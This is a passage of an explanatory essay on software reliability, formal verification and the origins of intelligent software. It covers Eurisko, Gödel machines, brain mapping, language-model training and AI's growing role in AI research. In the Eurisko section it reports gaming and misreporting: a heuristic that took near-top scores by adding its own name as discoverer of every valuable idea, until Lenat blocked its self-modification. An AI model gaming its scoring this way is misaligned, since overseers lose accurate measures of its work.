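George Dyson, a historian of technology, offered a different reply. McCarty quoted him recalling a 1956 paper in which the mathematician John von Neumann explained how to build reliable organisms from unreliable components. Dyson argued that bad code on good hardware gives the same results as good code on bad hardware. He praised bad code because he thought it was pushing computers towards the fault-tolerant methods of living cells.

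The simplest version of von Neumann's idea is a majority vote. Suppose three copies of a component each give the wrong answer with probability *p*, and the machine accepts the majority's answer. The majority is wrong only when at least two copies are, which happens with probability 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about one time in 3,400. More copies reduce the errors further.

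This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Parts that wear out often do, but three copies of one program contain the same mistake and will all vote for the same wrong answer. Writing the programs separately helps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently to do the same job, and found that different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

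Lanier raised a related objection in 2003. Errors are easy to correct when the code is perfect and only its transmission is faulty. But if the code itself may be wrong, the code that corrects it may be wrong too, and so on without end.

Dyson's later remarks were more modest. According to the Long Now Foundation (2004), he said in a talk that the first computers ran small, sound programs on unreliable machines, and that the machines then became reliable while the problems moved into the growing code. In an essay that Boing Boing (2005) excerpted, he wrote that getting reliable results from sloppy code had replaced the older problem of getting them from unreliable machines. Von Neumann had solved the older problem, but his solution does not carry over to the new one.

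### How fast algorithms improve

In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson measured one kind of software progress directly, by surveying 113 families of algorithms, each a group of methods for solving the same kind of problem. About half had improved little or not at all. But on problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% had improved at least as much as users had gained from better hardware. Better algorithms, such as the fast Fourier transform, often save the most computation on the largest problems. So the mathematics that Lanier blamed for slow software can also produce very large gains.

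For language models, the usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute had halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that it fell faster, by a factor of nine each year, for the models that made the best use of their compute at the time. The table compares both estimates with the version of Moore's law that Lanier used.

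| What improved | Gain per year | Time to halve the cost or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, in Lanier's version of Moore's law | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Language-model training, from Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times (range 1.8 to 5.3) | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Language-model training, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | 3.8 months (range 2.3 to 7.6) |

The ranges are wide, but in every case the software improved faster than the hardware Lanier described. His claim that software techniques had not kept up no longer holds, at least for this kind of program.

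It is less clear that steady invention caused the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of those between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more with more compute, and compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year. Progress in algorithms may therefore have followed the growth in compute. That would partly support the belief Lanier attacked, that better hardware makes software better as well as faster.

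None of these figures measures reliability. A new model that makes as many mistakes as the old one but takes a ninth of the compute to train counts as a ninefold improvement.

### Proving that a program will not crash

Testing finds faults only on the inputs someone tries. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. Another program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof.

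For decades, few people could afford to prove software correct. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of program, or about 435 lines of program per person-year. CompCert, which translates programs into machine instructions, has proofs eight times as long as its own code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). As late as May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reported that the expense kept verified code rare in production.

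AI is well suited to writing proofs that software is correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He expected AI to make verification much cheaper.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

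The proofs build on existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. Claude turned such tests into specifications and proved that the programs meet them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee a normal exit on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

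The work also exposed faults that testing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of them. One, in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Attackers often exploit such errors to take over a computer.

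The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip, a type much less common in ordinary computers than x86. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced that experts had produced, with the help of AI models, a checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux.

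A more serious limit is that a program can run without crashing and still be wrong. A library that answered every question wrongly would pass if it exited normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says that such mistakes break the implicit rules for how a program should work, and that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

For this reason, the 123 libraries and the 20 person-years can't be compared directly. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification describes, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. Claude has produced some proofs of that stronger kind. According to OpenNET, it proved that the zlib data-compression code in the core of Linux follows its published standard.

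Even the weaker guarantee is a substantial answer to Lanier. Claude removed one large class of crashes and security breaches from old code without replacing the code. Lanier also wanted software that people could modify safely. Programmers used to have to repair the proof by hand when they changed a verified program. If an AI model can repair it instead, they can check the guarantee again after every change.

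Automatic checking also makes brittleness less harmful. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof of a famous theorem about whole numbers in 11 days. That is longer than the limit Lanier predicted for programs, although a proof does not have to serve customers or work with other software. A proof is as brittle as any program, since one invalid step ruins it, but the checker finds that step at once. Users of an ordinary program may not discover its faults for years.

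### Deciding what a program should do

Brooks wrote that even perfect verification could only establish that a program meets its specification, and that the hardest part of the job is arriving at a complete and consistent specification. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software was largely doing what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

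This problem has become more prominent because proofs are now easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked a Claude model to restate some of the company's code in mathematical form and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but deny that finding them this way shows the code is correct. They argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification and thinks AI has brought it into the mainstream, but he does not trust a system merely because someone has verified it.

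AI models can write specifications too. ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, reports a test from May 2026 in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems. Under the test's own stricter scoring, the figure was 81.3%. These results weaken Brooks's argument only a little, because someone had already decided what each program should do. Brooks thought that customers could not know what they wanted until they had tried a version of it, however much care was taken in advance.

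Whether software must stay unreliable therefore depends on the kind of fault. Crashes and memory errors persisted largely because checking every case took more work than people could do, and machines can now do much of that work. The difficulty of deciding what a program should do is closer to intrinsic, since it remains no matter who or what writes the code. It is especially severe for seed software because, while "never crashes" is easy to state precisely, nobody has written a specification of general intelligence that a proof checker could use.

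## If people cannot write intelligent software, where could the seed come from?

Lanier doubted that people could write the seed software, or that computers would become smart without it. Researchers have tried to write a seed by hand, copy the human brain, evolve programs and train them. Hand-written seeds never got far, and the largest complete brain maps are of insects. Evolving programs did little for software in general until trained models began generating the changes. Training produced today's leading AI models, and its core program can be short enough to read in an afternoon.

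### Eurisko, a program that changed its own rules

Eurisko, the best-known hand-written attempt, was already old when Lanier wrote. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had started with 115 ideas about sets, altered and combined them, and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM's share of good ideas fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after about 200 discoveries. Lenat blamed AM's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. They suited sets, but AM had moved on to numbers and could not write new heuristics for them.

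Eurisko was supposed to find new heuristics as well as new ideas. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that changing a heuristic written as one lump of code almost always made it useless, so he divided each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots, such as the conditions for using it and the actions it recommends. A small change to one slot usually left a rule that still made sense, so heuristics could work on other heuristics.

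Eurisko had its greatest success in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of up to 100 warships and make about 50 choices for each ship. It ran for 1,300 hours, simulating battles and deriving design rules from the results. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won the 1981 national tournament. It won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat looked through the results about every twelve hours, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%.

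Eurisko improved its own code a little. It found that a fast test of whether two things are identical could sometimes replace a slower one, and it made the substitution in its own functions. Most of these substitutions introduced bugs, though a few helped. Lenat also hoped Eurisko would rewrite the code that controlled its whole search, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

Some heuristics exploited the scoring system. One earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable idea, and Lenat had to prevent Eurisko from modifying part of its program to stop such exploits. Another heuristic was to delete all heuristics that the machine had made, but Eurisko happened to delete that one among the first, which ended the deletions.

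Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory, and people had to enter more concepts by hand for each new field. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. Others hardly reused his ideas, partly because few could study the program. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that outsiders found Eurisko's code in public archives only after he died in 2023. Eurisko supports Lanier's view of hand-written seeds, since it made real discoveries with an expert's help but could not safely change the part of itself that mattered most for further improvement.

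### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky hoped to improve on earlier attempts by designing a mind that understood its own source code. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he blamed earlier failures on the search for a single principle of intelligence. He proposed a system of many specialised parts on five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. People would build a primitive version of every part, giving the whole at least a little general intelligence, which would then help to build the rest.

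The first machine in this plan can be less capable than the one in Good's, but it must still program well enough to improve a mind. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, mentions critics who saw a "Catch 22" here, because the process would need superhuman ability to get started. He also gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing, because a faster copy applies the same tricks as the original. As of 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that kept getting better at improving itself.

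Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2022 two of its staff, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, wrote in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's top guess when nothing in AI worked very well. At that time, it seemed likely that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Instead, people found fairly crude methods that produced a lot of intelligence without much understanding. Soares and Bensinger concede that the institute was slow to see how much those methods might achieve. They also say that seed AI was never the main reason for discussing self-improvement, but a reader replied that the institute had intended to build one.

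A more modest project did produce a working system from a small hand-written seed. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) gave a program some initial knowledge and goals and let it watch people hold mock interviews about recycling. After about 20 hours, it could play either the interviewer or the interviewee without a mistake, using a vocabulary of 100 words, though nobody had given it the grammar. The designers prevented it from rewriting its own motivations. The program learned a skill that nobody had programmed, but that skill falls far short of designing a better program.

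### The Gödel machine and its proofs

Eurisko's changes to itself often made it worse. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a machine that could never make itself worse, provided that its assumptions were true. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

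The machine starts with two programs. One tries to solve whatever problem its owners have set, and the other searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, which are formal statements that it takes as true. They describe the hardware, the starting code, the rewards and whatever people know about how the surroundings behave. The machine's utility is the total reward it can expect from the present moment *t* until the end of its life at *T*:

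*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each moment, and E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The proof searcher produces possible rewrites together with possible proofs. It makes a rewrite only if it can prove that

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep searching).

Continuing to search has value because it might turn up a better rewrite later. A machine that takes this into account won't accept a small gain now if it can expect more by waiting. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite it makes is the best available, given its axioms and its initial search method.

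Some rewrites are easy to justify. If a change doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make, the machine can prove that it is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making it or leaving the code alone. But most useful changes to an AI system are harder to prove worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for an AI programmer. Adding one may not help, because a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the model in another. The result depends on how the model was trained and on the jobs it will receive, and nobody has axioms from which to derive it.

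The search for a proof can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's method tries short proof-writing programs first and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, all equally likely at the start, and the right program is 20 instructions long. The search may then take about 10<sup>20</sup> times as long as running that program alone. If the program runs in a millionth of a second, the search could last three million years.

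Gödel's theorem adds a limit in principle, because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. This did not worry Schmidhuber, who thought people could not do much without a proof either. That is the weakest part of his case, because programmers improve software every day without proving anything, by trying a change and seeing whether it helps.

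AI models now find proofs far faster than people can, so the long search is less of an obstacle, but they have not supplied the missing axioms. Proving that a new design will be better at science would require a model of much of the world, whereas proving that a program never crashes requires a model of a chip and an operating system.

Researchers have therefore kept the self-rewriting but dropped the proofs. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several systems that use test results where proofs are unavailable. Schmidhuber has worked on one of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), this machine judges a program by how well all its descendants perform, because a program that scores well may still be bad at producing better ones. If such a system knew the descendants' performance perfectly, it could, under some reasonable assumptions,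 do what a Gödel machine does. In practice it has to estimate that performance from tests, which can be misleading.

### Copying the brain

Kurzweil told Lanier that people need not invent the software of intelligence, because they could copy it from the brain. He complained that Lanier had ignored this, his main argument, and had accused him of relying on a miracle. Kurzweil expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and software of human-level intelligence by about 2030. As evidence that the work had begun, he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Watts's software could pick out one speaker against background noise.

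Kurzweil estimated how much information the brain's design contains to show that the task was manageable. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, for a total of 800 million bytes. Much of the genome repeats itself, and he calculated that without the repeats it holds only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word took up. A list of the brain's 100 trillion connections would be about a million times longer than the genome, so the genome can't specify each connection. It must describe a process that grows a roughly wired brain, which experience then refines.

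The estimate leaves out the machinery that reads the genome. The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2010 that genes build a brain only through the interactions of proteins and cells, which the sequence doesn't specify. A short description may also be extremely hard to find. The number of possible 23-million-byte files has about 55 million digits, and evolution took billions of years to produce this one.

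Brain mapping has advanced a lot since 2001 but is far behind Kurzweil's schedule. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, which has about 139,000 nerve cells and more than 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, some 600,000 times as many. In April 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, about one five-hundredth of the whole.

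A wiring diagram also leaves out some of what a working copy needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, and in 2025 researchers were still trying to make a simulated worm behave like a real one. Simple simulations of the fly's brain have correctly predicted which cells set off feeding, so wiring diagrams are already useful to biologists, but nobody has yet made a seed from one.

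Kurzweil allowed for other routes, including the "self-organizing methods such as neural nets" used in his own field, pattern recognition. His genome argument supports these methods better than it supports copying. If a short program plus a great deal of experience can produce a human mind, people might write a different short program and supply the experience themselves.

### Evolving it

Evolution is the only process known to have produced intelligence without any intelligence to start from. But Lanier doubted that it could write software, calling it "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing". For example, it has produced excellent feet, fins and claws, but no animal with wheels.

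Evolution is limited because it keeps a change only if it helps at once. It is like a walker in fog who wants to reach the highest peak but takes only uphill steps, and so stops on top of the first small hill. Yudkowsky gave a numerical example. Suppose that a working eye needs five genes, that an animal lacking any one of them is blind, and that each gene occurs independently in 20% of the population. Only one animal in 3,125 (0.2<sup>5</sup>) then has all five, so selection can hardly favour any of them. Evolution therefore has to build eyes in stages that are each useful, whereas a designer can change all five parts together.

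Kurzweil agreed that one huge evolutionary program would get stuck, although he pointed out that evolution had made wheels indirectly, by making people. Lenat had seen the problem in his experiments. When Eurisko simulated the evolution of animals, random mutation led almost nowhere. Progress became rapid once heuristics guided the mutations, so that thicker fur, more fat, whiter fur and smaller ears could appear together in one generation. Lenat also found that a random change to a large program nearly always breaks it.

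Lanier acknowledged that evolved designs had some success. In 2006 NASA launched small satellites with an antenna designed by an evolutionary program, a bent wire that an engineer would be unlikely to draw. But an antenna has only a few dozen adjustable features and a simulator can score each version, and neither is true of software in general.

The method became much more powerful when language models started to propose the changes. A model that has learned from millions of programs doesn't edit at random, and it can make several related changes at once. Zhang and colleagues built their Darwin Gödel Machine this way. It starts with a single agent, an ordinary program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent studies its own failures on a set of programming problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into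 its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit programs.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on one test and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. The archive directly addresses Lanier's worry about getting stuck. Weaker agents stay in it and can become ancestors of better ones, so performance can drop for a while before it improves. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, the results were worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later systems with higher scores, though they used different models and selections of problems.

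Lanier also objected to evolved software because he thought a layer of a system that changes fast cannot change much. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network running on Linux that would grow until it had an insight and rewrote the operating system beneath it. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly supports his objection. It rewrites only the program around its language model, while the model itself and the rules for choosing parent programs stay fixed. Nearly all of its ability to write code came from the model's training, before any rewriting began.

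### Turing's child machine

Fifty years before Lanier, Alan Turing considered how much work it would take to write an intelligent program by hand. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might need about a billion binary digits. He could write a thousand a day, so sixty people could finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing, and he wrote that a faster method seemed desirable.

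Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Turing compares the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". People would program the mechanism and fill the sheets by teaching. Turing expected the teaching to take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

This avoids the Catch 22 because a program that learns can be simple and start with no skill, while a seed that has to redesign itself must already be clever. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself until it was nearly as good as the world's best players. Tesauro had not written its strategy. Lanier's statement that people had given "absolutely no evidence" was therefore a little too strong even in 2000, although backgammon is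 a very narrow skill.

### What people write and what training supplies

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probabilities depend on the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the calculation. People design the calculation but initially set the weights at random, so an untrained model produces gibberish.

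Training then repeats four steps.

1. The program takes a passage from a large collection of text and turns it into tokens.
2. The model gives a probability, *p*, to the token that actually comes next.
3. The program calculates the error, −ln *p*, which is small when the model gave the right token a high probability.
4. For every weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and it moves the weight a little in the better direction.

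In its simplest form, the last step sets new weight = old weight − *η* × slope. The slope is the change in error for a small change in that weight, and *η* is a small number that people choose. A method called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one pass, so the program does not have to test the weights one at a time.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanoGPT, a minimal program of this kind. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

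| Part | Where it comes from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the model | People write it | About 300 lines of code |
| Training loop | People write it | About 300 lines of code |
| Text | People wrote it earlier, for other purposes | About 8 million web pages, or 9 billion tokens |
| Weights | Training sets them | About 124 million numbers |

That is about 200,000 weights for every line of code. At the start of training, the model's error is about 10.8, which is equivalent to guessing at random among some 50,000 tokens. After four days on eight powerful chips, the error is about 2.85, equivalent to guessing among 17 tokens. By then the model writes grammatical English, though nobody has given it any rules of grammar.

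The 600 lines rely on a large library of mathematical code, but Karpathy later wrote a version without one in about 1,000 lines of the language C. The programs that train leading models are much longer because they filter enormous amounts of text and coordinate thousands of chips. Developers also train those models further on practice tasks, rewarding good answers. People write the tasks and the scoring, or have other models write them, but training still sets the weights.

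Training differs from blind evolution in ways that answer both of Lanier's objections. The slopes show which way is downhill for every weight at once, so the program doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. Training also seems to get stuck less often than one would expect. It gets stuck only where no direction leads downhill, and a model with millions of weights has millions of directions. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that most apparent dead ends in such large networks still have a way down. Training finds good weights, though nobody has proved that it finds the best ones.

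The weights are also a layer that changes both quickly and greatly. In four days, the output of the same 600 lines of code goes from noise to fluent sentences. With other data, the same kind of program learns to translate, write code or predict the shapes of proteins. Trained networks therefore break Lanier's rule about layers, which held for germs and Java applets.

Lanier was also too dismissive of speed. He mocked the idea that computers would become smart as they became fast, and speed alone would have achieved nothing. But training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Karpathy's small model is trained on about 300 billion tokens, counting repeats, which takes roughly 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The fastest computer in the world in November 2000 would have needed about a year and a half to train it, and about 2,000 years to train GPT-3, the much larger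 model that OpenAI described in 2020, so nobody in 2000 could have discovered by experiment how well this method works.

### How Lanier's objection fares

If "the process" means learning, people have already written the software that starts it, and Lanier was wrong to suggest that they couldn't. If it means a chain of machines that design better machines, whether he was wrong depends on what trained models can do in AI research.

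Lanier would have been right about a narrower claim, that people cannot write intelligent software by hand. Nobody has ever hand-written a program that can hold a general conversation or build a large piece of software, and the people who tried, including Lenat, did not come close. Trained models can do both, although nobody wrote those abilities into them. Lanier meant the phrase "somehow become smart on their own" as a sneer in 2000, but it now describes fairly well what happens to a model's weights during training, except that the process is no longer mysterious, since anyone can read the code that does it.

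The result is still mysterious, and Lanier's complaint about this has held up better. He wrote that many AI practitioners had sunk into a "cynical lack of concern" with how their programs might actually work. Turing had expected the ignorance, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". A programmer can't find out why nanoGPT's model produced a particular word by reading all 600 lines of code, because the choice depends on 124 million numbers in the model.

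Many researchers are trying to understand how trained models work, and they have made some progress. In March 2025 a group at Anthropic traced the steps inside one of the company's Claude models and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is much less than an engineer knows about a bridge. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have improved itself by understanding its own design, but a trained model has no readable design to consult. The model can help write a better training program and then train a successor, which takes far more time and compute than editing a few lines of code.

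### "There Is No A.I."

Lanier, who now works at Microsoft, has not concluded that machines have become smart. In *There Is No A.I.*, an essay in The New Yorker in April 2023, he argued that a model such as GPT-4 mixes people's work, rather like a much larger Wikipedia combined using statistics. He called the technology "an innovative form of social collaboration" and thought it safer to treat it as a tool than as a creature. He proposed "data dignity", under which a system would keep track of the people whose work most influenced each result, so that they could get credit and perhaps payment. He also wanted AI systems to stop being black boxes.

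He has kept to this view. *How to Picture A.I.* (2024), also in The New Yorker, explains how the models work to readers without technical training. He suspected that some of his colleagues resisted such explanations because they preferred to approach AI mystically. *Your A.I. Lover Will Change You* (2025) is about people who become attached to chatbots, and he again worries about the effect on the people.

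Lanier is right that the models depend on human work. Karpathy's 600 lines would learn nothing about English without the web pages, and the people who wrote those pages supplied most of what fills Turing's notebook. In that sense, millions of people wrote the seed without knowing it, which is a good argument for giving them credit.

The models can do more than rearrange what people already know. Some trained systems use no human examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, was given only the rules of chess and Go and became stronger than any person by playing against itself. Language models start from human text, but they can go beyond it. In November 2026, OpenAI's model produced the first proof of how few operations the Fourier transform needs. If a proof like that counts as recombining human work, then so does most of mathematics, since human mathematicians also build on what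 they have read.

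## Can today's AI systems design their own successors?

As of December 2026, AI systems cannot design their own successors by themselves. AI models write most of the code behind the next models and run many of the experiments, but people still set most of the goals. Public models have done badly when researchers asked them to invent a training method or complete an open-ended research project. Whether trained models can serve as seed software depends on how much of AI research they can do.

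Making a successor to a language model involves at least six jobs:

- choosing a direction, such as deciding which weakness to work on next
- inventing methods, such as a new way to train
- writing the code that prepares the data, trains the model and runs it
- running experiments, usually on small models first
- judging the results, including whether a gain is real
- supplying the chips, electricity and data

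Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has made a more detailed list of over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Every new model requires all of these tasks, so people are still needed even if machines can do all but one.

### Writing the code

AI has probably taken over more of the coding than of any other part of building AI systems. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its main collection of programs. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

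Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Favaro and Clark thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

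Some of this work is needed to train a successor. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while such work would normally take two or three days.

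OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Task lengths are measured by how long a person would take. On tasks of four to eight hours, the agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Some of the rise may therefore come from researchers learning what to delegate.

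Success also varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. That failure rate is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because Anthropic's count includes work that an engineer merges after directing and correcting Claude. The same work would not count as a success for an agent working alone.

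### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

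The possible speedup depends on how slow the starting code is, so there is no reason to expect real training runs to become 52 times faster. The human figure also covers less than a day's work, so it doesn't show how much a person could speed up the code in a month. Even so, the rise from a threefold to a 52-fold speedup on the same task is large, and the task is a small version of work that AI companies do constantly.

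Better models also make people faster at such work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a poll, though the experiment covered only one task.

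In another project, Anthropic let agents choose the experiments as well as run them. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise machines more capable than themselves. The score had a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The measure of success was the share of the gap that a method recovers:

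share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached about 65 and the agents more than 79. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute.

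Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. More importantly, the result did not carry over cleanly to the large production models that Anthropic offers to customers. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents were very good at raising a particular score, but a successor would have to be better at far more than one test.

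### How long a task can they finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an AI model can do alone. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR has people attempt a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

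Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. A model with a 27-hour horizon often finishes tasks of that length in much less than 27 hours, but it fails half the time, so nobody can rely on it for such work.

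The exact horizons are uncertain. For the January 2026 version of the measure, METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

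A tenfold rise in an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, so the recent gains are, if anything, more impressive than the earlier ones.

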